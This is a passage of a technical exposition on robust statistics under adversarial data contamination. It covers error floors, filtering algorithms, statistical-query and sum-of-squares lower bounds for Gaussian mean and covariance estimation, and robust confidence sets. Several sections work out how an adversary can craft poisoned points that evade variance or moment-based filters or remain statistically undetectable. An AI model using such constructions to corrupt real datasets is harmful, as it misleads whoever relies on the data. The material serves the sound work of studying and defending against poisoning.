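An adversary that can replace points can move the mean without raising the variance. Suppose ε = 1% and the adversary moves the top 1% of clean points along some line to their mirror images on the other side of the mean. The sample mean shifts by 0.053 standard deviations. The moved points are as far from the true mean as before, so the variance around the true mean stays the same, and the variance around the new sample mean falls by about 0.3%. A filter that tests for excess variance therefore can't detect the shift, however many directions it tests together.

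The median along that line would be off by only 0.025. But the statistician does not know which line the adversary used, and the mean and covariance matrix contain no information about it.

An adversary that can only add points cannot do this. Suppose the true mean along a line is δ, and the adversary adds points so that the contaminated data has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. To cancel the clean mean, the poison must average −(1 − ε)·δ/ε, so its average square is at least the square of that number. The average square over all the data can then equal 1 only if

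δ ≤ ε/sqrt(1 − ε),

which is about ε. Any larger shift changes the mean or the variance of the data visibly.

The mirror-image attack leaves a trace in the third moment. The average cubed deviation from the sample mean along that line is about −0.24, compared with zero for a Gaussian. An algorithm could look for such traces by estimating all the third moments, of which there are about 167 million in 1,000 dimensions. But a more careful adversary can make the third moments match a Gaussian's too, and then the fourth. Each additional order of moment multiplies the number of quantities to check by roughly d.

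### The statistical query lower bound

Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2017), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians*, turned this idea into a lower bound for a broad class of algorithms. A statistical query (SQ) algorithm chooses bounded functions and receives each function's average over the data distribution, correct to within some tolerance τ. It has no access to individual data points, and the error in each average can be the worst possible within that tolerance. Estimating such an average to within τ from real data takes about 1/τ² points.

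The bound applies to replacement contamination, even if the adversary acts before seeing the sample. For any constant c above 0 and up to 1/2, consider an SQ algorithm that guarantees an error of order ε·(log 1/ε)^(1/2−c). It needs either a number of queries exponential in some power of d, or a tolerance finer than

d^(−Ω((log 1/ε)^(c/2))),

where Ω(·) means "at least a constant multiple of". Both costs grow faster than any polynomial in d and 1/ε. Setting c = 1/2 gives the case of error ε, where the exponent is of order (log 1/ε)^(1/4). The standard filter can run on statistical queries and already achieves ε·sqrt(log 1/ε), so no polynomial-time SQ algorithm can improve on its error by more than factors smaller than any fixed power of log(1/ε).

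The proof uses data that is standard Gaussian in every direction except a hidden direction v. Along v, the clean data follows N(δ, 1), but the adversary changes this to a distribution A. The first m moments of A match those of N(0, 1), so the corrupted data appears to be centred at zero although the clean data's mean is δ·v.

To build A, Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart leave the tails of N(δ, 1) alone and add a polynomial of degree m to the density between −C and C, where C is about sqrt(log 1/δ). The adversary removes clean points where the polynomial is negative and adds poison where it is positive. The coefficients are chosen to correct the first m moments. This changes the distribution by a TV of order δ·m²/C. An adversary with a budget of ε can therefore afford a δ of order

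ε·sqrt(log 1/ε)/m².

The division by C arises because a small mass moved a long way can offset a much larger shift in the centre. Matching more moments reduces this advantage for the adversary. When m reaches order (log 1/ε)^(1/4), the hidden shift falls to order ε.

The remaining step is to show that v is hard to find. The number of nearly orthogonal candidate directions grows exponentially with d, the dimension. If we project the data onto a line at an angle θ to v, the departure from a Gaussian, measured by the square root of the chi-squared divergence, shrinks by a factor of |cos θ|^(m+1). For a random line, |cos θ| is about 1/sqrt(d), so with d = 1,000 and m = 3, the factor is about one in a million.

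For almost every candidate v, a query therefore has nearly the same answer as for N(0, I). If the tolerance is larger than the difference, the algorithm may receive the answer for N(0, I), which rules out very few candidates. It must then make exponentially many queries or use a tolerance small enough to detect moments beyond the m-th.

### An algorithm that nearly matches the bound

In the same paper, Diakonikolas and colleagues give an algorithm that reaches an error of order ε under replacement. Its running time and sample size are both about d^(O(sqrt(log 1/ε))), times a factor that depends only on ε.

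The algorithm extends filtering from variances to higher moments. It first runs the standard filter and shifts the data so the estimated mean is zero. It then estimates all moments up to an order k that is a constant times sqrt(log 1/ε). If a moment differs too much from its Gaussian value, some polynomial of the data has an average that clean points could not produce, and the algorithm removes points where that polynomial is extreme. Eventually, the moments match in all but a few directions, and the algorithm searches those directions exhaustively.

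In the other directions, the algorithm relies on the one-dimensional fact that, for large enough k, if a contaminated Gaussian matches the first k moments of N(0, 1), its true mean is within order ε of zero. The hard instance shows that k must be at least of order (log 1/ε)^(1/4), and the algorithm uses k of order (log 1/ε)^(1/2). The true complexity lies between the two corresponding powers of d.

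### What the barrier covers

The SQ bound does not depend on any unproven conjecture, but it covers only SQ algorithms, which include filters and methods based on eigenvectors, moments and local search. Some efficient algorithms fall outside this class. The classic example is Gaussian elimination, which quickly learns parity functions from noise-free examples, although no efficient SQ algorithm can. Another efficient non-SQ algorithm might still reach order ε under replacement. In the 2023 paper, Diakonikolas and colleagues cite a similar lower bound for tests based on low-degree polynomials as further evidence against this.

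The barrier is computational, since even a statistical query (SQ) algorithm can reach error of order ε under replacement with a near-optimal number of samples if it is given exponential time. Letting the adversary delete points as well as add them only doubles the information-theoretic floor when ε is small, but it appears to change the order of the error that efficient algorithms can reach.

The lower bound is also super-polynomial in d only if ε shrinks as d grows. For a fixed ε, d^((log 1/ε)^(1/4)) is a fixed power of d. Leaving out its unknown constant, the exponent is about 1.5 at ε = 1% and 1.9 at ε = one in a million. The bound therefore does not rule out a practical algorithm at a fixed ε such as 1%.

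If an adversary can only add data, a defender can in principle avoid the logarithm, but the clean data must be Gaussian, or similarly symmetric and well concentrated, with a known covariance. According to the 2023 paper, when the covariance is unknown, polynomial-time SQ algorithms need on the order of d² points to get the error below order sqrt(ε), while an exponential-time method can reach order ε with a number of points proportional to d.

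No result from 2025 or 2026 appears to have changed either side of the gap. The closest recent work, *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination* (2026), studies a missing-data problem in which an adversary can selectively hide clean points but cannot add any points. There is no error floor in this setting, because the error can approach zero as the sample grows. The paper still finds a trade-off between sample size and running time, and gives a computational lower bound and an algorithm that nearly matches it.

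## The floor for covariance

The filter for the mean assumes that the statistician knows the covariance matrix of the clean data. If not, they have to estimate it from the same poisoned points, and contamination sets a floor on the error of that estimate too. For Gaussian data, the floor is again of order ε regardless of the dimension, but what this guarantees depends on how we measure the distance between two matrices.

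We can assume that the clean data has mean zero by replacing points with scaled differences between pairs. If x and x′ are two clean points, (x − x′)/sqrt(2) has mean zero and the same covariance as x. Pairing at most doubles ε, since a pair is corrupted only if at least one of its two points is poisoned.

### Two measures of error

Spectral error is the largest error in the estimated variance along any direction. The relative form measures the error as a fraction of the true variance, while the absolute form, ‖Σ̂ − Σ‖, does not rescale it. A small absolute error is enough for finding the directions of greatest variance, but the relative error can still be large in directions where the data barely varies.

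Relative Frobenius error is the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) of Σ^(-1/2) Σ̂ Σ^(-1/2) − I. Multiplying by Σ^(-1/2) on both sides corresponds to rescaling the data so that the true covariance is I (whitening). In suitable axes, the matrix is diagonal and its diagonal entries are the relative errors in d orthogonal directions. The norm combines these errors, so many small ones can add up to a large one.

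Suppose the true covariance in 10,000 dimensions is I and the estimate is 1.01·I. The spectral error is 0.01, but the relative Frobenius error is 0.01·sqrt(10,000), or 1. Along any one line, the TV between the two Gaussians is only 0.0024. In the full space it is about 0.28, because the squared length of a point averages 10,000 under the true Gaussian and 10,100 under the estimated one, with a standard deviation of about 141.

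For small errors, the TV distance between the true and estimated Gaussians is within a constant factor of the relative Frobenius error. It is about 0.24 times the error if one direction is wrong and 0.28 times if the error is spread evenly over many. The estimated Gaussian therefore gives roughly correct probabilities for every event only if the relative Frobenius error is small.

This also explains why the floor does not grow with the dimension d. If an additive adversary can make two Gaussians indistinguishable, they are at most ε/(1 − ε) apart in total variation distance, so their covariances differ by at most order ε in relative Frobenius norm, whatever d is. At ε = 1%, the adversary can hide a difference in variance of at most about 4.2% along one direction, or about 0.036% along each of 10,000 directions.

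Sampling error depends on the choice of norm. A covariance matrix has about d²/2 separate entries, and n clean points determine each to within order 1/sqrt(n), so the relative Frobenius error of the sample covariance is about d/sqrt(n). Its spectral error is about 2·sqrt(d/n). Reducing the sampling error to order ε therefore takes about d²/ε² points in Frobenius norm and d/ε² in spectral norm. With 1,000 dimensions and ε = 1%, that is ten billion points for Frobenius norm and ten million for spectral norm.

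### The variance in one dimension

The two-distribution argument gives the exact floor for a single variance. If one Gaussian has variance 1 and the other has variance r > 1, their densities cross at ±x, where x² = r·log(r)/(r − 1), and

TV = 2·(Φ(x) − Φ(x/sqrt(r))).

At ε = 0.1, an additive adversary can make two distributions with a TV distance of 1/9 indistinguishable, which gives r ≈ 1.59. The same contaminated data could then come from a distribution with variance 1 and added points more than 1.12 from the centre, or from one with variance 1.59 and added points nearer the centre. The best compromise is the geometric mean of the two variances, which is wrong by a factor of 1.26 in both cases.

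No estimator can guarantee a smaller factor, and a simple one achieves this factor. It takes the 66th percentile of |x|, which is close to the crossing point, and rescales it to estimate the standard deviation. The more familiar median absolute deviation divides the 50th percentile of |x| by 0.6745, that percentile's value for a standard Gaussian. Its variance estimate can be off by a factor of 1.31.

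The same calculation gives the floor for other values of ε, expressed as the factor by which the variance estimate can be too high or too low.

| Contamination fraction ε | Additive | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| 5% | 1.12 | 1.23 |
| 10% | 1.26 | 1.52 |
| 25% | 2.05 | 3.13 |

For small ε, the relative error is about 2.1·ε under additive contamination and 4.1·ε under replacement.

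### The floor in many dimensions

Chen and colleagues prove that, under additive contamination, the best achievable spectral error for a Gaussian covariance is of order

sqrt(d/n) + ε,

provided that the largest variance is below a fixed constant. Their estimator extends the median absolute deviation to many dimensions through a quantity that they call matrix depth. For a candidate matrix Γ and a direction u, it counts the share of points with (u·x)² at most uᵀΓu and the share with (u·x)² at least uᵀΓu, and keeps the smaller share. The depth of Γ is the lowest such share over all directions. For clean Gaussian data the deepest matrix is 0.455·Σ, because half the points along any line have a squared distance below 0.455 times the variance. The estimator finds the deepest matrix and divides it by 0.455.

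Knowing the structure of the covariance matrix in advance reduces only the sampling term. If each coordinate is correlated only with the k coordinates on either side of it, d becomes k + log d in Chen and colleagues' rate. With d = 10,000 and k = 10, that is about 19, but the contamination term is still ε. Matrix depth is hard to compute, and Chen and colleagues recommend the unstructured estimator only for data with up to about ten dimensions.

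Minasyan and Zhivotovskiy extend the result to replacement contamination and remove the dependence on d. Except with probability α, the absolute spectral error of their estimator is at most

c·‖Σ‖·( sqrt(r(Σ)/n) + sqrt(log(1/α)/n) + ε ),

where c is a constant and r(Σ) is the effective rank. As with the mean, a few dominant directions make the sampling error small even if d is huge. No such bound exists for relative Frobenius error, because whitening makes every direction equally important.

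Minasyan and Zhivotovskiy's estimator matches medians of |x·ξ|, where ξ is a random vector close to the direction of interest. It needs rough values for the effective rank, the largest variance and a few related quantities, most of which the statistician can estimate from the contaminated data. It takes exponential time, and they know of no polynomial-time algorithm that matches their bound, even with sqrt(ε) in place of ε.

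### The covariance filter

A faster method treats covariance estimation as mean estimation. If x has mean zero, the average of the matrix xxᵀ is Σ. If we list the entries of each xxᵀ as one long vector, Σ becomes the mean of a new dataset, and a filter can search for directions in which that dataset varies too much.

A direction in the new space corresponds to a symmetric matrix A, and the projection of xxᵀ onto it is the quadratic polynomial xᵀAx. The 2016 paper by Diakonikolas and colleagues gives a filter that works as follows:

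1. Compute Σ′, the average of xxᵀ over the remaining points.
2. Whiten the data with this estimate by replacing each x with y = Σ′^(-1/2) x, and discard any point whose squared length is far above d.
3. Consider every quadratic polynomial p(y) = yᵀAy − trace(A), scaled so that p² averages 1 for a standard Gaussian. Find the one whose square has the largest average over the data.
4. If that average is at most 1 + C·ε·log²(1/ε), where C is a constant, return Σ′ and stop.
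5. Otherwise, remove the points at which p is too far from its median, and go back to step 1.

Finding the polynomial in step 3 means finding a top eigenvector, as in the basic filter, but in d(d + 1)/2 dimensions instead of d. For d = 1,000, that is 500,500 dimensions.

Using the filter requires knowing how much xᵀAx varies in clean data. That variation depends on fourth moments, which are averages of products of four coordinates. The covariance determines the fourth moments of a Gaussian, but not those of most distributions. When a Gaussian y has covariance I, the variance of yᵀAy is exactly 2‖A‖²_F, twice the squared Frobenius norm of A.

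The statistician doesn't know Σ, so the filter whitens the data with Σ′ instead. This is safe because Σ′ cannot be much smaller than Σ in any direction. An additive adversary can lower the average of (v·x)² to no less than 1 − ε times its clean value, by putting its points at zero, and a deleting adversary can lower it only slightly more. When poison inflates Σ′, the clean points vary less than they would if whitened with Σ, and the poison stands out by comparison.

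For example, suppose the clean covariance is I, ε = 1%, and the adversary puts half its points at +10 and half at −10 along some line. The variance along that line rises to 1.99. After whitening, the poison is at ±7.1, and the average square of the polynomial for that line is about 12.5 instead of 1, so the filter starts removing points. If the adversary uses ±3 instead, the variance rises only to 1.08 and the average square to 1.12. The threshold in step 4 is 1.21 even if C is only 1, so the filter stops with an error of 8%, about four times the floor.

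The filter's guaranteed error is of order ε·log(1/ε) because a quadratic polynomial p of Gaussian data has exponential tails. About an ε fraction of clean points have values of p beyond order log(1/ε), so poisoned points at that distance look like clean ones. They can shift the average of p by ε·log(1/ε) while adding only ε·log²(1/ε) to its variance. This is the sub-exponential floor for the mean, applied to xxᵀ. Diakonikolas and Kane give the guarantee in Mahalanobis distance, their name for relative Frobenius error, so it also bounds spectral error and total variation distance.

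### Removing the logarithm

If the adversary can only add points, an algorithm can reach error of order ε. The 2017 paper on learning a Gaussian by Diakonikolas and colleagues gives one that does so in TV. Its running time is polynomial in d but grows as (1/ε)^(O(log⁴(1/ε))) as ε shrinks. At ε = 1%, log⁴(1/ε) is about 450, so the guarantee has no practical use at that level. The paper leaves open whether the dependence on 1/ε can be polynomial.

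The problem is harder than for the mean because a quadratic polynomial of Gaussian data is skewed, so its median differs from its mean. The algorithm starts with a rough estimate of the polynomial's mean and repeatedly improves it. This works because clean values of the polynomial are weighted sums of squared Gaussians, and when two such sums have very different distributions, most of the difference is near their means, where there are many clean points.

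A second difficulty arises when the algorithm has good estimates of the covariance within a small subspace and within the remaining space, but not of the correlations between the two. Diakonikolas and colleagues project the data to produce contaminated draws from a Gaussian with identity covariance, whose mean encodes the missing correlations. They can then estimate this mean with the algorithm for robust mean estimation.

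If the adversary can also delete points, the logarithm appears unavoidable for efficient algorithms. The 2017 paper on SQ bounds by Diakonikolas and colleagues considers any constant c above 0 and up to 1, and any SQ algorithm with a spectral error of order ε·(log 1/ε)^(1−c). Such an algorithm needs either a number of queries exponential in a power of d, or a tolerance finer than

d^(−Ω((log 1/ε)^(c/4))).

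This holds even if the statistician knows that every variance lies between ½ and 2. The filter's error of ε·log(1/ε) is therefore close to the best possible for polynomial-time SQ algorithms, even when we measure error only in the worst direction.

### The cost of speed in data

Efficient algorithms also seem to need more data, even when the adversary deletes nothing. With unlimited computing time, order d points are enough to estimate every variance to within a factor of two. But Diakonikolas and colleagues show in their SQ paper that, for ε up to order 1/log d, an SQ algorithm that uses noticeably fewer than d² points needs a number of queries exponential in a small power of d. At d = 1,000, that means about a million points instead of thousands.

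This example shows where the d² comes from. Suppose ε = 1% and the clean data has variance 0.4 along a hidden direction v and 1 in every other direction. The adversary puts its points at ±7.8 along v, which brings the overall variance along v back to 1. The contaminated data now has the same first three moments as a standard Gaussian in every direction, although its variance along v is 2.5 times that of the clean data. The fourth moment along v is about 37, compared with 3 for a Gaussian, but the statistician would have to know v to check it. With far fewer than d² points, sampling noise in the fourth moments hides v.

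*Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (Diakonikolas, Karmalkar and colleagues, 2024) extends this barrier to sum-of-squares algorithms, which SQ bounds do not generally cover. These algorithms are convex programs that try to prove that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. If the data along v matches the first k − 1 moments of a Gaussian and meets some mild conditions, sum-of-squares programs of polynomial size fail with noticeably fewer than d^(k/2) points. In the example, k is 4, so this threshold is d² points. With enough points beyond d^(k/2), a simple method based on eigenvectors succeeds.

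The same theorem gives sum-of-squares barriers to removing the logarithmic factors from the filter's error. With a large enough fixed k, it applies to reducing the error by a constant factor below ε·log(1/ε) for the covariance, or below ε·sqrt(log 1/ε) for the mean with identity covariance. The lattice algorithm LLL is a known exception to such barriers. It finds v from order d points when the data along v takes only discrete values, but Diakonikolas and colleagues note that it fails as soon as those values contain a little noise.

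When ε is small, the extra data requirement shrinks. Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues (2024), in *SoS Certificates for Sparse Singular Values and Their Applications*, study how many points an efficient algorithm needs to estimate every variance to within 10% against a replacement adversary. Earlier algorithms needed about ε·d² + d points. Theirs needs about

ε²·d^(2+2γ) + d^(1+γ),

where γ is any positive constant, and its running time is n^(O(1/γ)). Lower bounds for tests based on low-degree polynomials suggest that no efficient algorithm can manage with much less than ε²·d² + d.

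With 10,000 dimensions and ε = 5%, the number of points required falls from about five million to about 260,000, ignoring constants, logarithms and γ. Once ε is below 1/sqrt(d), which is 1% here, contamination barely increases the amount of data the algorithm needs.

The improvement comes from a better way to certify that no small group of clean points accounts for much of the variance. For any subset T containing a share ε of n clean points, and any direction v, the older certificate uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

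(1/n)·Σ_{i∈T} (v·xᵢ)² ≤ sqrt(ε)·sqrt( (1/n)·Σ_{i≤n} (v·xᵢ)⁴ ).

An efficient algorithm can bound the fourth-power average only by order 1 + d²/n, so that certificate is useful only when n is well above ε·d². The new certificate uses a sum-of-squares program to bound products of many inner products between data points, but the running time grows quickly as γ shrinks.

### Outside the Gaussian class

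The floor for covariance is higher when the clean data may not be Gaussian. With ε = 1%, the clean data could be N(0, 1) without its most extreme 1% of points, which has a variance of about 0.925, or N(0, 1) without its central 1%, which has a variance of about 1.010. As in the truncation attack on the mean, an additive adversary can add the missing points, so the corrupted data is N(0, 1) in both cases. Every estimator must therefore be off by a factor of at least 1.045 in one of the two cases, compared with 1.021 when the statistician knows that the clean data is Gaussian.

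For sub-Gaussian data in general, the spectral floor is of order ε·log(1/ε). Minasyan and Zhivotovskiy cite trimming-based estimators that reach this rate, and explain why the logarithm remains in their error even on Gaussian data. In one dimension, such an estimator drops the largest values of x² and averages the rest. The adversary can place its points just inside the cutoff, where x² is of order log(1/ε), so the average includes all of them.

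If the statistician assumes only a bounded fourth moment, the floor is of order sqrt(ε), because a share ε of points at distance ε^(−1/4) adds sqrt(ε) to the variance while adding only 1 to the fourth moment. Suppose 9,999 of every 10,000 points come from N(0, 1) and one lies at +10 or −10 with equal probability. The variance is about 1.01 if the distant points are real and 1 if they are poison. The data look the same in both cases, so every estimator is off by at least about 0.5% in one of them, which is about 24 times the Gaussian floor at this ε.

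Relative Frobenius error has a much worse floor, which can grow with the dimension even for sub-Gaussian data. Suppose 99% of the data comes from N(0, I) and 1% from N(0, 2I). If the 1% is clean, the clean covariance is 1.01·I, and if it is poison, the clean covariance is I. These covariances differ by only 1% in any one direction, but by 0.01·sqrt(d) in relative Frobenius norm, which reaches 1 at d = 10,000. A statistician who knows that the clean data is Gaussian can rule out the possibility that the 1% is clean, because the squared lengths of the points would vary far too much for a Gaussian.

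The error floor for some heavy-tailed data is as low as for Gaussian data. Chen and colleagues prove an error rate of sqrt(d/n) + ε for elliptical distributions, whose density is constant on ellipsoids, under a mild condition on how the data spreads around its median distance. The class includes the multivariate Cauchy distribution, which has no variance. The target here is the scatter matrix, which describes the shape of the ellipsoids. Matrix depth uses only medians, so the tails do not affect it.

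### Estimating a mean when the covariance is unknown

With unlimited computing time, a statistician can estimate a Gaussian mean almost as accurately without knowing the covariance as with it. In one dimension, the median has the same error either way, and in many dimensions the floor is still of order ε standard deviations when the covariance is unknown.

The problem is harder for an efficient algorithm, because it can no longer determine how much of the observed variance comes from the clean data. Suppose ε = 1% and the clean data along some line is N(0.05, 0.76). An adversary that puts its points at −4.95 makes the overall mean 0 and the overall variance 1. A statistician who knew that the clean variance was 0.76 would easily notice the excess. Otherwise, the mean and variance look like those of clean data centred at zero, although the true mean is 0.05, four times the Gaussian floor.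 The third moment, about −1.1, reveals the attack to someone who knows the line, but the adversary can cancel it by moving a few of its points far out on the other side.

Shifts of this kind can reach order sqrt(ε), which is also the error of the filter for bounded covariance. Below this order, a d² barrier applies to SQ algorithms, and Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that nearly the same barrier applies to sum-of-squares programs of polynomial size.

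With enough data, the statistician can run the covariance filter first, whiten the data with the result, and then run the mean filter. The covariance estimate has a relative error of order ε·log(1/ε), so the whitened clean data may have an excess variance λ of that order. The mean filter's certificate then adds an error of order sqrt(ελ), which is ε·sqrt(log(1/ε)), the same as when the covariance is known. With ε = 1%, and ignoring constants, this reduces the error from about 0.1 to about 0.02 standard deviations. But in 1,000 dimensions it needs roughly d²/ε² points, or ten billion, while the filter for bounded covariance needs only about d/ε, or 100,000.

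The Euclidean error of the mean can also mislead when variances differ greatly between directions, because a shift that is small in absolute terms may be many standard deviations in a direction where the data barely varies. The covariance-aware error, ‖Σ^(-1/2)(μ̂ − μ)‖, measures the shift in standard deviations in every direction. Diakonikolas and colleagues give the first evidence that unknown covariance makes this error harder for efficient algorithms to keep small. They show that SQ algorithms and low-degree tests need at least about ε²·d² points to reach a small constant error. Their own algorithm nearly matches this bound and has an error of order sqrt(ε).

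Diakonikolas and colleagues show that an efficient algorithm can get the Euclidean error below order sqrt(ε) with fewer than d² points if ε shrinks slowly as the dimension d grows. It needs about ε^(2−δ)·d^(2+2γ) + d^(1+γ) points, where δ is a small positive constant, and its error is of order ε^(1/2+Ω(δ)) times the largest standard deviation. A larger δ gives a smaller error but requires more data.

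## Poisons that reproduce the statistics of clean data

The filters for the mean and the covariance both check for statistics that clean data would be unlikely to have. An adversary who knows this can try to make the poisoned dataset's statistics match those of clean data. This makes the poison harder to find, but it also restricts where the adversary can put its points. A closer match restricts them more, so the poison can't move the mean as far.

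### What it means to look clean

People use the term "in-distribution poison" in at least three senses, and the possible harm differs greatly between them.

Reproducing the statistics of clean data can mean that each poison point looks ordinary on its own, which is a very weak restriction in high dimension. With d = 10,000 and ε = 1%, a cluster of poison points no farther from the mean than a typical clean point still shifts the sample mean by one standard deviation.

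Reproducing the statistics of clean data can also mean keeping the moments a defender tests within tolerance. At ε = 1%, poison placed about three standard deviations from the mean, just inside a filter's tolerance, shifts the mean by about 0.03 standard deviations.

Poisons reproduce the statistics of clean data in the strictest sense when the whole contaminated distribution is one that clean data could have. No test can then tell the poisoned dataset from a clean one, however many points the dataset has. If the clean data is Gaussian with identity covariance, an adversary that can replace 1% of the points can shift the mean by at most 0.025 in this way.

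The last figure depends on which clean distributions the defender considers possible. If the defender assumes only bounded variance, a dataset with a few very distant points could also be clean, and the hidden shift can reach about 0.1.

### Detecting, identifying and correcting

A defender may want to detect that a dataset contains poison, identify the poison points, or correct the estimate. Success at one of these tasks does not imply success at another, and the error floor limits only how accurately the defender can correct the estimate.

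The least favourable poison for a Gaussian mean is detectable, because it raises the variance, but not correctable.

Here too, even someone who knows the true mean cannot identify which points are poison. If the true mean is 0 and ε = 10%, the poison begins at x = 0.140, and above that it makes up a fraction 1 − exp(−0.279·x + 0.039) of the points at x. This is about 21% at one standard deviation and 40% at two. Deleting every point near two standard deviations would remove three clean points for every two poison points.

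Poison can also be harmless and undetectable. Points scattered in random directions barely move the mean, and Diakonikolas and Kane note that such points may be impossible to distinguish from clean ones. A defender only has to deal with what they call "consequential outliers".

Correction does not require detecting poison or identifying the poisoned points. The median, for example, keeps the error to order ε without classifying any point, and it is computed the same way whether or not the data contains poison.

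### Matching the clean data that is really there

If poison leaves the mean and covariance of the dataset exactly unchanged, the sample mean and sample covariance are, by definition, as accurate as they would have been without it. This rules out the common worry that poison could damage an estimate without changing it.

Such poison can still be very unusual in other ways. In 1,000 dimensions, an adversary can place equal numbers of points at a distance of sqrt(1,000) from the mean in both directions along every axis. The poison has the same mean as the clean data and an identity covariance matrix. But at ε = 1%, it raises the average fourth power of the deviation from the mean along each axis from 3 to about 13.

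Any method that uses only the mean and covariance of the data gives the same answer as before the poisoning. Examples are principal component analysis and, if we treat the output as one of the coordinates, ordinary least-squares regression. Neural networks depend on much more than these two statistics, so this argument does not apply to them, and only experiments on trained models can show how much such poison harms them.

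The argument does not apply to other estimates of the mean either. Suppose the clean data come from N(0, 1) and poison makes up 10% of the dataset, with nine tenths of the poison at 1/3 and one tenth at −3. The poison has mean 0 and variance 1, so the sample mean and variance stay correct. But the median moves to 0.112, which is 80% of its worst possible error of 0.140. A defender who switched from the mean to the median as a precaution would do worse in this case, although the median's guarantee still holds.

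Because the clean mean is unknown, a defender can only check whether the data's statistics fit some possible clean distribution, not whether the poison has shifted the mean. An adversary can exploit this by making the poisoned data match the statistics of a clean distribution with a different mean.

### Imitating another distribution by replacement

If the clean data comes from N(0, 1) and the adversary can replace 10% of it, the adversary can turn the data into an exact sample from N(0.251, 1), because the total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.1.

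To do this, it removes some of the points below 0.126 and adds the same number above it. It removes about a quarter of the points near −1 and two fifths of those near −2. The new points fill the gap between the two bell curves on the right.

No test can detect this attack, because the poisoned data are a Gaussian sample with the right variance. The sample mean, the median, the trimmed mean and the filter all return about 0.251. Any other estimator that is accurate on clean data must do the same, since N(0.251, 1) might have been the clean distribution.

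The resulting error is 99% of the floor of 0.253. The slightly more damaging attack, which produces the even mixture of two Gaussians, raises the variance to 1.06, so a defender could detect it. For small ε, the two attacks cause almost exactly the same error, about 2.5·ε. An adversary that can replace points can therefore stay completely hidden and still cause almost as much error as with the detectable attack.

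### Imitating another distribution by addition

An adversary that can only add points has a harder task. The contaminated density must be at least (1 − ε) times the clean density everywhere, because all the clean points remain.

Suppose the clean distribution is N(0, 1) and the defender knows that its variance is 1. To pass as clean, the result would have to be N(Δ, 1). The ratio of this density to the clean one is

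exp(Δx − Δ²/2).

If Δ is positive, the ratio falls towards zero as x decreases. It eventually drops below 1 − ε, and matching N(Δ, 1) would then require fewer points in the left tail than the clean data already has there. The adversary cannot remove the extra points, so no shift, however small, can be perfectly hidden.

If the defender does not know the variance, the adversary can aim for N(Δ, s²) with s greater than 1, which has thicker tails. The following condition comes from a direct calculation, not from the literature. The ratio of the two densities is now

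(1/s)·exp( x²/2 − (x − Δ)²/(2s²) ).

The exponent is smallest at x = −Δ/(s² − 1), where it equals −Δ²/(2(s² − 1)). The ratio has to be at least 1 − ε even at that point. Taking logarithms gives

log s + Δ²/(2(s² − 1)) ≤ −log(1 − ε).

Inflating the variance uses part of the budget through log s, but it also reduces the part that a given shift uses. At ε = 10%, the best compromise is about N(0.108, 1.114). The poison that produces it has a mean of 1.08 and a variance of 1.09. Its density touches zero near −0.95, and about 96% of its mass lies to the right of that point.

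For small ε, the largest hidden shift is close to ε, while the floor is about 1.25·ε. This adversary must therefore give up about a fifth of the damage it could otherwise do in order to stay perfectly hidden.

| Contamination fraction ε | Largest hidden shift, additive, unknown variance | Floor, additive | Largest hidden shift, replacement | Floor, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
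| 5% | 0.052 | 0.066 | 0.125 | 0.126 |
| 10% | 0.108 | 0.140 | 0.251 | 0.253 |
| 25% | 0.311 | 0.431 | 0.637 | 0.674 |
| 40% | 0.589 | 0.967 | 1.05 | 1.28 |

In many dimensions, a shift is much harder to hide from a defender who knows that the clean data varies equally in every direction, even if the defender doesn't know how much it varies. To hide a shift in one direction, the adversary must inflate the variance in all d directions, so log s in the condition becomes d·log s. The largest hidden shift falls to about ε/sqrt(d), or 0.001 at ε = 1% and d = 100. The error floor does not fall with it, because the adversary can still use an attack that the defender detects but cannot undo.

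### Hidden shifts in a finite sample

Even when the variance is known, an additive adversary can hide a small shift Δ in the mean from a defender with a finite sample. The contaminated data has too many points in one tail compared with N(Δ, 1), but if Δ is small, the excess lies so far out that the sample is unlikely to contain any of it.

For example, if ε = 5% and Δ = 0.014, the two densities become incompatible only beyond about 3.7 standard deviations. In a million points, the expected excess there is about 0.4 of a point, so no test can reliably detect the attack. Even with a trillion points, the adversary can hide a shift of about 0.008 equally well. Both shifts are much smaller than the floor, but the sampling error with a million points is only about 0.001.

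Hidden shifts of this kind make it hard for a defender to say how accurate an estimate is. Luo and Gao (2024), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, study a statistician who knows that ε is at most 5% but not its actual value, and who cannot estimate it because the poison is arbitrary. The median has an error of order 1/sqrt(n) + ε without using ε at all. But an interval that reliably contains the true mean cannot have a length of smaller order than

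1/sqrt(log n) + 1/sqrt(log(1/ε)).

This holds even if the data is clean, because the interval must allow for the possibility that an adversary made the data look clean.

Luo and Gao also give an interval that attains this order. It works because an additive adversary cannot remove clean points from a tail. If the true mean were far to the left of the data's centre, clean points would fill the left tail, so a thin left tail gives a lower limit for the mean. Similarly, a thin right tail gives an upper limit.

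With its published constants, the interval is too long to be of much practical use. On a million clean points, at 95% confidence, it is about 0.9 standard deviations long, compared with 0.004 for the classical interval. A defender who assumes the worst case of ε = 5% can report the median plus or minus 0.07 standard deviations, which is a much shorter interval. The published interval becomes shorter than this one only at sample sizes that no real dataset could reach.

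Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions*, extend the result to d dimensions, where log n becomes log(n/d). They also find a computational barrier, because a statistical query algorithm needs either exponentially many queries or a tolerance finer than d^(−Ω(m)) to guarantee a region with a diameter of order 1/sqrt(m).

The paper's algorithm takes about d^(O(m)) samples and steps. It starts from a robust estimate, then uses a linear program to look for a reweighting of the data whose moments up to order m match those of a Gaussian centred at that estimate. Ignoring constants, halving the diameter from 1/2 to 1/4 in 1,000 dimensions raises the number of samples and steps from 10^12 to 10^48. By contrast, polynomial-time algorithms can estimate the mean without knowing ε, with an error of the optimal order.

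### How large a trusted sample must be

A defender may be able to collect some points that the adversary cannot touch. The simplest use of them is to ignore the poisoned data and average the trusted points. With m trusted points, the error is about sqrt(d/m). This is below the additive floor of sqrt(π/2)·ε if

m > d/(1.57·ε²).

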